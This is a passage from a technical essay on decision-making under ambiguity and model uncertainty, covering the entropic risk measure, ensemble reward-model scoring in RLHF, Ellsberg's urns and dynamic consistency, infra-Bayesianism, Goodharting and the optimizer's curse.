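where rᵢ is the payoff under model i. The probabilities have to sum to one, so we add a multiplier ν for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero:

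rᵢ + τ(log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1) − ν = 0

Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ)

The adversary therefore tilts the agent's beliefs exponentially towards low payoffs. Under the tilted beliefs, log(qᵢ/pᵢ) equals −rᵢ/τ − log Z, so the adversary's cost comes to −Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ − τ log Z. Adding the expected payoff cancels the first term and leaves

V = −τ log Z = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

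This is the entropic risk measure. For NOVEL, it gives the same values as the smooth ambiguity model but splits each one into an expected payoff and the adversary's penalty.

| τ | Tilted probability of the −10 model | Expected payoff under tilted beliefs | Adversary's cost | Entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 4.40 | 0.30 | 4.71 |
| 10 | 0.62 | −2.87 | 4.18 | 1.31 |
| 1 | almost 1 | −10.00 | 1.61 | −8.39 |

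At τ = 100, the penalty for changing the odds is so large that the adversary hardly changes them. At τ = 1, the adversary makes the −10 model almost certain, and the value is above −10 only because of the penalty of 1.61.

An ordinary expected-utility agent with utility −exp(−r/τ) would accept the same amount for certain in place of the gamble. So an agent that trusts its beliefs and has this utility function values every option exactly as a risk-neutral agent facing the adversary does. Only linear and exponential utility functions allow this match, a result that Föllmer and Weber trace to de Finetti in 1931.

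The entropic measure isn't coherent, because its value doesn't scale in proportion to the payoffs. At τ = 10, NOVEL is worth 1.31, but doubling every payoff makes it worth −4.81. An agent choosing only between SAFE and NOVEL would take SAFE, but if every payoff were halved it would take NOVEL, because NOVEL would score 1.67 and SAFE would score 1.

### The mean, the worst member and the variance penalty

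For large τ, we can see what the formula does by expanding it. To second order, E[exp(−r/τ)] is 1 − E[r]/τ + E[r²]/(2τ²). Taking the logarithm, keeping terms up to 1/τ² and multiplying by −τ leaves the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Writing μ for the mean, σ² for the variance, and κ₃ and κ₄ for the third and fourth cumulants, which describe lopsidedness and the weight of the tails, the full series begins

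V = μ − σ²/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − κ₄/(24τ³) + …

If the payoff has a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero and the first two terms are exact.

Hahami and colleagues use this series to connect three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble, a set of k models trained for the same task. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model is trained on people's comparisons of outputs and a language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The last column shows the results of treating the five accounts of NOVEL as an ensemble.

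| Rule | Score for members' values r₁ … r_k | Relation to the entropic measure | NOVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ | limit as τ grows without bound | 5 |
| Worst member | minᵢ rᵢ | limit as τ approaches 0 | −10 |
| Variance penalty | mean − λ · variance | first two terms of the series, with λ = 1/(2τ) | 5 − 56.4λ |

A developer who picks one of these rules therefore also picks a τ or assumes a shape for the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the variance penalty's good results with language models are a sign that real ensembles produce fairly symmetric, single-peaked scores. They recommend setting τ to the coefficient that already limits how far training can move the language model from its starting point, so that λ needs no tuning. But they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes. The limit on training has no fixed relation to how unreliable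 the reward models are, so this choice looks more like a convenient default than a consequence of the theory.

NOVEL's payoffs are far from bell-shaped, and the variance penalty can make its score too high or too low. With λ = 1/(2τ), the score is 5 − 28.2/τ, which falls to COIN's 4 at τ = 28.2, whereas the entropic value falls to 4 at about τ = 31.5. At τ = 30, an agent using the variance penalty takes NOVEL, which scores 4.06, but an agent using the entropic value takes COIN, because NOVEL's value is 3.94. The penalized score is too high here because NOVEL's bad case is much further from the mean than its good cases, and only the later terms of the series capture this asymmetry.

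Below a τ of about 2.6, the penalty is too harsh. At τ = 1, NOVEL scores −23.2, although no model predicts a payoff below −10. Hahami and colleagues point out the same problem with an ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect answer highly while two flag it. No weighting of the models could justify a score below the lowest one any of them gives.

A variance penalty can lead an agent to turn down free money. Suppose a free ticket pays 10 under one of the five models and nothing under the others. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 16, so at λ = 1/2 it scores −6, and the agent prefers to do nothing, which scores 0. The ticket's entropic value with the matching τ of 1 is 0.22. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) discusses a repair that lets the agent set aside part of any payoff before calculating the score. The agent would ignore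 8.75 of the 10, and the ticket would score 0.125, so the agent would accept it. However, raising the prize from 10 to 1,000 would leave the score unchanged. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) identifies this flaw in the repaired rule, under which a larger payoff never lowers the score but sometimes doesn't raise it.

### When uncertainty raises a score

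Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula in which uncertainty makes an option look better:

τ log E[exp(r/τ)]

The derivation starts from the assumption that the probability of an output being optimal is proportional to exp(r/τ). If the reward r is uncertain, the agent averages that probability over the possible rewards, and the formula follows. Its value is never below the mean. For NOVEL it is 5.27 at τ = 100, 6.90 at τ = 10 and 8.60 at τ = 1, and it approaches the best model's 9 as τ shrinks. In the series, the variance term and every second term after it change sign.

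Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian use of an uncertain reward when robustness isn't a concern. That description depends heavily on the assumption about what the agent averages. Ramachandran and Amir showed that an agent that averages the reward itself gets the plain mean. The bonus appears only because the agent here averages an exponential of the reward, which gives high values much more weight.

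The argument for optimism is stronger when the agent can learn from what it tries. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) trains agents on the mean reward plus σ²/(2τ), where σ² measures uncertainty about the environment. As it learns, the agent adjusts τ to keep a bound on its total regret low. This agent outperformed other exploration methods in DeepSea, an environment designed to make exploration difficult. An agent like this would play NOVEL early and find out whether the −10 model is true.

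In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) describe a single algorithm that can be optimistic or pessimistic. It estimates how much a policy's long-run value varies across plausible models, and one parameter determines whether that variance counts for or against the policy. They use the optimistic setting when the agent can explore and the pessimistic one when it has to learn from a fixed dataset. Pessimism seems sensible with a fixed dataset because the agent can't correct an overestimate by trying the action.

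### Caution about outcomes and caution about models

The adversary's power depends on which probabilities it may change. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of applying a concave utility function U to an agent's return, the total reward it collects:

- Each outcome: average U(return) over every outcome of every model. The adversary can tilt both the models and the chance events within them.
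- Each model's average: apply U to the expected return under each model, as φ does in the smooth model, then average over models. The adversary can tilt only the probabilities of the models.

With the exponential curve applied to each model's average, the agent in the running example takes NOVEL when τ is above 31.5 and COIN when it is lower. With the same curve applied to each outcome, it takes NOVEL when τ is above about 24.5, COIN when τ is between 3.3 and 24.5, and SAFE below that. So when τ is between about 24.5 and 31.5, the agent that dislikes every kind of risk takes NOVEL, while the agent that dislikes only ignorance takes COIN. This happens because aversion to chance also lowers COIN's score, which makes NOVEL relatively more attractive.

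Eriksson and Dimitrakakis prefer the second version for problems like autonomous driving, where they consider the system nearly deterministic and attribute most of the uncertainty to missing information. Under this version, the agent becomes less cautious as it learns. In the running example, the clue that lowered the probability of the −10 model from 1/5 to 1/9 also raises NOVEL's average over the worst half of the models from 1 to 4.33, so the agent averse only to ignorance switches from COIN to NOVEL. Later work keeps this feature. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a coherent measure to the posterior over models, and its objective becomes the ordinary one when the posterior settles on the true model. In *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026), the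 agent recalculates its risk and the best policy as the posterior changes.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested their objective in two environments. In a small grid world, the agent estimated each action's value separately under every model and chose the action with the highest average utility across models. Over about 100 runs, the cautious and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing slightly in how often they fell. The risk-seeking agents explored too much and had higher regret. This is a weak test of caution because the uncertainty shrank as the agents gathered data.

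In the second test, an option-pricing problem with a continuous range of states, the agent that maximised CVaR over models was overly cautious, and so was the entropic agent with τ = 1,000. The agents with τ = 100 and τ = 10 should have been even more cautious, but they behaved much like an ordinary risk-neutral agent. The formula doesn't explain this order. A more likely cause is the training method, which estimates a ratio of exponentials from sampled models. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis say that sampling models took a lot of computation and that reducing the method's variance is very important for harder problems. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard the objective is to optimise than of how τ affects behaviour.

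### Separate measures for chance and ignorance

An agent can also be cautious about both kinds of uncertainty, to different degrees. In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) propose a composite measure that applies one coherent measure to the outcomes within each model, then another to the resulting scores across models. They prove that the combination is coherent, so it too is a worst case over some set of distributions.

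The composite measure differs from a single measure applied to all the outcomes pooled together. Suppose an agent receives NOVEL and COIN together and adds their payoffs. The ten equally likely totals are three 9s, three 17s, 8, 16, −10 and −2, and the worst half average 2.8. Under the composite measure, COIN adds nothing to NOVEL in the worst half of tosses in any model, and the worst half of the models then average 1. The composite adversary is stronger because it can double the probability of both a bad toss and a bad model. It can raise the chance of the −10 total from 1/10 to 4/10, while the pooled adversary can raise it only to 2/10.

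Eriksson and colleagues tested the composite measure in a driving simulator with five lanes and ten other vehicles. Their agent used four neural networks, each trained on about a third of the data, chosen at random, to predict a full distribution of returns. They compared the composite measure with an additive version, which they prove is equivalent to averaging the within-model scores. Disagreement between models therefore has no effect on the additive version, which would score COIN at 0 and NOVEL at 5 in the running example. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with standard errors for the crashes.

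| Objective, with the same four-network ensemble | Average return | Average return in worst quarter | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 26.56 | 20.88 | 617 ± 100 |
| Additive | 26.82 | 21.54 | 646 ± 128 |
| Composite | 27.43 | 24.16 | 341 ± 44 |

The additive agent crashed about as often as the risk-neutral one, so most of the improvement seems to come from caution about disagreement between the networks. The test doesn't show what the agent gives up by being cautious in this way, though, because the simulator's reward function penalises unsafe driving, so an agent that crashes less also tends to earn more.

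In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) argue for pooling the models' predictions when an agent has to learn from a fixed dataset. They want the agent to avoid both actions the data don't cover, where its models disagree, and actions with highly variable results. They prove that, if the models' predictions and the noise around them are both normally distributed, the pooled variance is proportional to the sum of the two variances, so a single measure penalises both. In a one-step example, an agent maximising the mean chose an action outside the data. An agent maximising its average over the worst tenth of outcomes stayed within the data and chose a less variable action there over the one with the highest mean. This is simpler than using two measures, but the agent can't be more cautious about one kind of uncertainty than the other.

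In tasks with many steps, an agent that applies CVaR to its total return can change partway through which actions it treats as risky. Rigter and colleagues therefore apply the measure at each step, using the averaged predictions of all the models. The effect of this depends on the measure and on the kind of uncertainty. One example is the earlier agent that commits in advance to ten rounds of one option, with a fresh toss but the same true model each time.

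| Measure | Ten rounds of COIN, applied to the total | Ten rounds of COIN, applied at each step | Ten rounds of NOVEL, applied to the total | Ten rounds of NOVEL, applied at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst half of outcomes | 30.2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Entropic, every outcome, τ = 10 | 32.2 | 32.2 | −83.9 | 13.1 |

An agent that applies CVaR at each step ignores the way good and bad tosses cancel out, so it would prefer ten rounds of SAFE, worth 20, to ten rounds of COIN. The entropic measure handles independent tosses correctly, but it treats the model as if it were drawn again at each step, and so leaves out the possibility that NOVEL pays −10 in all ten rounds.

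## Whether it is rational to penalise one's own ignorance

A cautious agent can judge ten rounds of a gamble differently when it considers them together than when it considers them one at a time. Critics see such mismatches as a sign that ambiguity aversion is irrational. Some of their objections apply only to a series of decisions, but the oldest applies to a single choice.

### Objections to a single choice

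Savage defended the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. If he would buy after either a Democratic or a Republican win, he should buy without waiting for the result.

The same reasoning applies to Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Bet III pays $100 on red or yellow and bet IV pays $100 on black or yellow, so the choice between them matters only if the ball is red or black. Someone who would rather bet on red than on black should therefore prefer III, but most people preferred IV.

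The usual defence is that the yellow payoff matters to someone who cares about known odds, because adding it to a bet on black turns an unknown chance into a known one. The sure-thing principle assumes that an agent can judge the payoffs in each event separately, and an ambiguity-averse agent rejects that assumption. Still, because yellow either comes up or doesn't, the argument from the businessman is hard to dismiss.

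John Harsanyi objected to maximin on different grounds. In a 1975 critique of the philosopher John Rawls, he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one nearby and a very good one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should take the tedious job, however unlikely a crash is.

Harsanyi's example of the traveller who stays in New York because the plane might crash seems decisive against Wald's rule as a general guide to life. It is a much weaker objection to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which judges each option by the worst of several priors. An agent whose priors all put the chance of a crash below one in a million presumably flies. It stays in New York only if at least one of its priors makes a crash fairly likely. But the theory doesn't specify which priors to include, so an agent that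 chooses them carelessly can still be as timid as Harsanyi's traveller.

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) reply that following the axioms can also be irrational. They imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. A listener who doesn't know whether the words refer to enzymes or grammatical structures might say 1/2. But the listener could also say 1/4, by giving equal probability to the possibilities that cydophines are a kind of abordite, that abordites are a kind of cydophine, that the two never overlap, and that they are logically unrelated. Savage's theory requires the listener to settle on a single probability, even though any choice would be arbitrary.

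Consistency is also a low standard. A person who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom and never change their mind. Gilboa and colleagues therefore also want beliefs to have some justification in evidence, and they expect this requirement to conflict with consistency. In one of their examples, a health official is considering a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. They think it would be irrational to pick a prior arbitrarily and act on it. The official could instead keep to standard practice or plan for the worst case. They concede that neither is perfectly rational, since the first favours the status quo and the second violates the sure-thing principle.

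This is a good argument against false precision, but it doesn't remove the arbitrariness. In the running example, the worst-prior rule switched from NOVEL to COIN when the set allowed the −10 model a probability above about 0.253. An agent that can't justify a single probability may be just as unable to justify where the range ends.

### When news arrives before the choice

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, examine decisions made over time. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding free information. *Economics and Philosophy* published their article with several replies in a special issue on ambiguity aversion.

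Suppose a referee looks at the ball and announces whether it is yellow, and only then does the agent choose between bets III and IV. If the ball is yellow, the choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, the agent updates each of its priors by Bayes' rule. Writing B for the prior probability of black, the new probability of red is

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + B)

B can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so this ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the new probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

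| Lowest probability of winning | Bet III (red or yellow) | Bet IV (black or yellow) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1/3 | **2/3** |
| After "not yellow" | **1/3** | 0 |

The agent planned to take IV, but after hearing "not yellow" it takes III. An expected-utility agent can't reverse its plan like this. It prefers IV beforehand only if it thinks black is more likely than red, and ruling out yellow doesn't change which of the two is more likely.

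An agent that doesn't foresee the reversal can lose money for certain. Suppose it holds bet III and its utility is linear in money. It pays $1 to swap III for IV and, if the referee then says "not yellow", pays another $1 to swap back. If the ball is yellow, the agent has spent $1 on a swap that made no difference. Whatever the colour, it ends up poorer than if it had kept III.

An agent that foresees the reversal knows that it will choose III if it listens to the referee. Before the announcement, it values III at $33.33 and IV at $66.67, so it would pay up to $33.33 for the referee to keep quiet.

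Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts these results but disputes that they are embarrassing. The reply starts from two properties of expected-utility agents:

- Consequentialism: what the agent does at any point depends only on what can still happen.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start.

Together, the two properties are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with the usual way of updating. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices must therefore give up at least part of one property. A theory can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in its attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three, which is the trade-off Siniscalchi's title refers to.

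On this account, the agent that silences the referee is paying for commitment, not avoiding information it dislikes. The announcement would change its preferences, and it can't bind itself to the original plan. To separate the need for commitment from the value of information, Siniscalchi changes the example so that the information is useful. Without the announcement, the agent can bet on red or yellow together, or on black alone. With it, the agent can choose a colour after learning whether the ball is yellow. If the agent could commit, it would plan to bet on yellow after "yellow" and on black after "not yellow". That plan wins with probability 2/3, while the best bet without information wins with probability 1/3 in the worst case, so the announcement is worth $33.33. Without commitment, the agent would bet on red after "not yellow", and the announcement is worth nothing.

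More generally, information can't hurt an agent that can commit to any plan, because the agent can commit to ignoring the information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the appeal to commitment. They object that a smoker who throws away a packet of cigarettes is guarding against a physical craving, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent is guarding against a way of thinking that it could drop. Siniscalchi answers that the theory should apply only to people who have already reflected on their preferences and kept them. This is a fair defence of such people against the charge of incoherence, but it is less helpful to someone who hasn't yet settled on a decision rule. For that person, possibly having to pay $33.33 to avoid information is a reason to look for a different rule.

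Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that Ellsberg's subjects were misapplying a habit from games against opponents, as if the experimenter were trying to make them lose. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many subjects in so many countries made this mistake. Halevy's results also count against the explanation, because his subjects picked their own winning colours.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the literature hasn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but proposes that a rational agent should aim for robustness, which is different from avoiding ambiguity. Robust choices depend on the context, so Nehring thinks they can legitimately violate the standard consistency conditions. Minimax regret depends on context in this way, since it switched from SAFE to COIN when NOVEL was withdrawn.

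Plan reversals are a risk only for agents that receive new information after making a plan, update their beliefs, and plan again before choosing. An agent that chooses once on the information it already has can't reverse its plan, and neither can one that fixes its whole policy in advance and follows it without replanning.

### Evidence that widens the range

Before the announcement, the agent knew that the probability of red was exactly 1/3. After hearing "not yellow", it knew only that the probability was somewhere from 1/3 to 1, so the evidence made its beliefs less precise. In some cases, called dilation, this happens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

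Ellsberg's two urns provide an example. One is half black and half red, and the other is an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball from each and tells the agent only whether their colours match. Let p be the chance of black from the unknown urn. The probability that the known urn's ball is black is then p if the colours match and 1 − p if they differ. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, either message leaves the agent completely ignorant of a probability they previously knew to be 1/2.

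Suppose the agent must then choose between a sure $40 and a bet that pays $100 if the ball from the known urn is black. Before the message, the bet is worth $50 and the agent prefers it. After either message, the bet's worst-case value is $0 and the agent takes the $40. It knows in advance that it will do this, so it would pay up to $10 not to hear the message. An agent with a single prior that treats black and red symmetrically keeps its probability at 1/2, so it has no reason to avoid the message.

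The wider range has some justification. If the agent learns that the colours match, a bet on the known urn becomes a bet on the unknown one, about which it knows nothing. The problem comes from combining the wider range with a rule that depends only on its worst end.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that the sure-thing principle is less compelling for these two urns than for the three-colour urn. Applying it here requires an event such as "the two colours differ", and a person who draws from only one urn would never find out whether that event had occurred. In the three-colour urn, the corresponding event is drawing a yellow ball, which is part of the original problem and which anyone can check. A person who makes one bet therefore has less reason to follow the principle with two urns, but this argument no longer applies once somebody announces whether the colours match.

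### Rules that keep the agent to its plan

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restore consistent plans by restricting the set of priors. Siniscalchi describes their approach as the most popular in applications. Each prior consists of a probability for each piece of news and probabilities conditional on that news. Epstein and Schneider require the set to include every combination of these parts, even when they come from different priors.

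For the three-colour urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". Multiplying the two lowest values gives red a probability of 1/9, and multiplying the two highest gives 1. The worst case for bet IV is now 0, because red might be certain, and the worst case for bet III is still 1/3. The agent prefers III both before and after the announcement, so it keeps to its plan. But it no longer makes Ellsberg's choice, and it acts as though it didn't know that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. It would also need a different enlarged set if the referee planned to announce something else.

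Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the original priors and give up consequentialism. Their agent chooses which priors to update based on its original plan and the options it had. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that such an agent can be influenced by sunk costs. Suppose the agent will bet on red or black if it learns that the ball isn't yellow, and can pay a fee beforehand to receive $100 if the ball is yellow. At a fee of $30, the best plan is to pay and then bet on black, which is worth $66.67 − $30 = $36.67 in the worst case. At a fee of $40, that plan is worth only $26.67, so the agent doesn't pay and plans to bet on red, which is worth $33.33. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it therefore bets on black if it paid the fee and on red if it didn't, even though the fee no longer affects what either bet would pay.

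Siniscalchi doesn't find the sunk-cost example compelling, because the fee only determines which plan was best at the start. A related worry is that the same information can leave Hanany and Klibanoff's agent with different amounts of doubt, depending on what an outcome it has ruled out would have paid. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black, and the agent learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow. Depending on what yellow would have paid, the agent may treat red and black as equally likely, or it may let the probability of red range from 1/2 to 1.

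Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor), is a more ambitious attempt to make maximin work over time. It is motivated by the problem that the world is too complicated for any agent's hypotheses to include an exactly correct model. The agent therefore uses partial hypotheses, such as "every other bit is 0" for a stream of bits, which leaves the other bits unspecified. Each partial hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set.

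Kosoy and Appel, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, use an example to show why updating each distribution separately isn't enough. An agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. COPY gives a reward of 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says, but after heads it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" is best after tails, but the best answer after heads depends on the environment.

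| After the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads", counting only this branch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Say "tails", counting only this branch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "heads", averaging over both branches | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails", averaging over both branches | 0.5 | 0.75 | **0.5** |

An agent that looks only at the current branch sees no difference between the two answers. Before the toss, it would have planned to say "tails" every time. Kosoy and Appel's update rule preserves that plan by storing an extra number with each distribution, the expected payoff from the branches that didn't happen. The agent also leaves the updated probabilities unscaled, so they add up to less than one. It then adds the stored number to the expected payoff in the current branch and takes the worst case across the distributions.

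The same method solves the urn problem. If the urn has no black balls, the yellow branch contributes $66.67, so the total is $100 for betting on red and $66.67 for betting on black. If the urn has 60 black balls, the yellow branch contributes nothing, and the totals are $33.33 for red and $66.67 for black. Black has the better worst case, so the agent sticks with bet IV. It keeps to its plan by counting payoffs that can no longer happen, so infra-Bayesianism, like Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, gives up consequentialism.

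In return, the theory provides a minimum level of performance. A class of hypotheses is learnable if a sufficiently patient agent can do almost as well under each one as if it had known from the start which was true. If the real environment satisfies a hypothesis in a learnable class, the agent's long-run expected payoff is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The agent will do better if the environment isn't hostile, but the theory doesn't establish how much better. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction by Brittany Gelb, extends the approach to planning problems where the agent knows only a set of possible probabilities for each action's outcomes. For a one-off choice, the rule is ordinary maximin over a set of priors, so the sure-thing objection applies in full.

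### Caution from ordinary expected utility

A Bayesian can accept that caution is often wise and still see no need for a special rule. Suppose the agent adds a sixth model to the running example, in which NOVEL pays −1,000, and gives it probability ε. NOVEL's mean becomes 5 − 1,005ε, which is below COIN's 4 once ε exceeds about one in a thousand. Above that threshold, a risk-neutral expected-utility agent turns NOVEL down, with no plan reversals and no reason to avoid information.

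Caution can also come from the utility function, as Stuart Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). Goodharting means maximising a proxy so hard that the goal it stands for suffers. In Armstrong's example, a robot can collect reward on a left square or a right square, with a centre square between them. It thinks there is a 50.1% chance that only the left square counts and a 49.9% chance that only the right one does. To maximise expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever.

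Armstrong argues that this is the correct policy for the problem as stated, though it looks reckless. Someone who cares only about the right square, and doesn't yet know which square the robot will consider more likely, would still want the robot to pick one square and stay, because moving back and forth wastes turns in the centre.

The answer changes if the rewards have diminishing returns. If n turns on a square are worth √n and the robot has 100 turns to divide (ignoring travel time), it spends about 50.2 on the left and 49.8 on the right. In Armstrong's version, returns diminish much more slowly and the task never ends, but the robot still keeps returning to both squares. On this view, people fear Goodharting because they know their values aren't linear. For example, a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than a world with both.

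In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong applies the argument to worst-case rules. If a designer has a good reason for using a minimum, that reason can go into the prior or the utility function, where the agent can weigh it against other things. Suppose one in a thousand features of the world is essential, and the agent can't tell which. A Bayesian agent treats losing any one feature as losing about a thousandth of the total value, while an agent that maximises the minimum treats it as losing everything. Worse, if one feature is already lost, the second agent will sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it.

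One commenter on the post objects with the example of an enemy who lays landmines where they will do the most harm. If a driver can't predict the enemy's choices, planning for the worst placement seems right. This is a good case for using the minimum, but it depends on knowing that there is an enemy. In the agent's case, choosing NOVEL doesn't make its payoff worse.

The Bayesian approach asks a lot of the designer. Armstrong's 2019 post ends with four conditions for not worrying unduly about Goodharting:

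- The agent averages over the possible reward functions and doesn't just maximise the most likely one.
- The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the prior doesn't penalise it, for example for being complicated.
- The reward functions are on comparable scales, so that one with large numbers doesn't dominate.
- If the ideal reward function has diminishing returns, the agent's calculations include them.

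Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to guarantee. Abram Demski had already argued in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that an average of several flawed goals may just be another flawed goal. Even if the true utility function is among the candidates, when its probability is below one half the agent may find an option that is terrible by that function and good by all the others, as NOVEL is when the −10 model is true. Armstrong replied in the comments that this holds only if the true function is roughly linear in resources, and that if losing something essential causes a steep drop in utility, the average will usually reflect it. This reply works only for a designer who knows that such drops exist and roughly where they are. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for applied decision theory in general, since maximising a simplified utility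 function can do harm.

The agent's choice can depend on the probability of the sixth model, which nobody knows. At one in 2,000, NOVEL has a mean of about 4.5 and the agent takes it. At one in 500, the mean is about 3 and the agent takes COIN. With no record of similar disasters, a designer could hardly defend one figure over the other. A worst-case rule makes the figure unnecessary, but the designer still has to decide whether to include the sixth model and whether to add disaster models for SAFE and COIN.

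## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An agent that doesn't mind ignorance still has a reason to mark an option down. Most agents have to estimate payoffs from limited evidence, and an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate will usually get less than it estimated, even if each of its estimates is right on average.

Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and an agent estimates the value of each with an independent normal error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one is high only because of its error, and the highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects about 1.54 on average and gets 0.

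*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The average overestimate grows with the number of options, from 0.85 with three equally good options to about 2.04 with thirty. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. For three options with evenly spaced true values, a gap of 1 between neighbours reduces it to 0.54, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. A gap of 2 reduces it to 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Their original simulation contained an error and understated the last two overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05.

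Overestimating the winner makes the choice worse when some estimates are noisier than others, but not when all the options are equally good. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box is exact and reads 50. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those nine reads 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than the first box holds. On average, the highest of nine labels like these is about 12 too high.

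### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before comparing the options. Suppose the true values are normally distributed around a mean m with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e. A raw estimate V then becomes

shrunk estimate = m + w(V − m), where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because every estimate moves towards m, and noisier estimates move further. In the example with ten worthless options, the correct prior has m = 0 and s = 0, so the weight w is 0 and the agent estimates that each option is worth 0.

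The method works because a shrunk estimate is a posterior mean, the option's average true value given the evidence. The estimates already determine which option ranks highest, so picking that option reveals nothing further about its value. The average disappointment is therefore zero for any set of estimates. The method doesn't involve risk aversion, because the agent only compares posterior means.

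But the prior has to be right. Suppose the true values of ten options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest raw estimate averages 2.18, but the true value of that option averages 1.09.

| Agent's assumption about s | Weight w | Predicted value of winner | True value of winner | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
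| No shrinkage | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 (too wide) | 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 (too narrow) | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.09 | −0.65 |

The same option has the highest estimate in every row, because all ten estimates shrink by the same proportion. The prediction still matters if the agent could choose a guaranteed payoff of 1.5 instead.

With many options, the agent can learn something about the prior from the estimates. Their variance should be about s² + e², so if the errors have a variance of 1 and the estimates have a variance of 2, s is probably close to 1. This is a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, the approach Smith and Winkler used. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modeling blog, mentions an article by the blogger that used the same approach a year after Smith and Winkler.

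Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal models a charity evaluator comparing programmes whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Some of the evaluator's estimates are much noisier than others, so a programme with a noisy estimate can rank above a better one. For example, an estimate of 150 lives with an error of 100 shrinks to 75, while an estimate of 120 with an error of 30 shrinks only to 110.

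### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner that can keep trying its options has some protection against the curse, because it finds out when an option is overrated. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of records, so it lacks this protection. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a medical system recommending treatments that look effective in limited data but are unproven or unsafe.

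The standard response is to score each option by a lower confidence bound, which is its estimate minus a margin that grows with its uncertainty. Researchers usually start with the bandit problem, in which an agent chooses among k options with unknown average payoffs. If option a has n(a) records with an average payoff of μ̂(a), the agent picks the option with the highest value of

μ̂(a) − β/√n(a), where β = √(2 log(k/δ))

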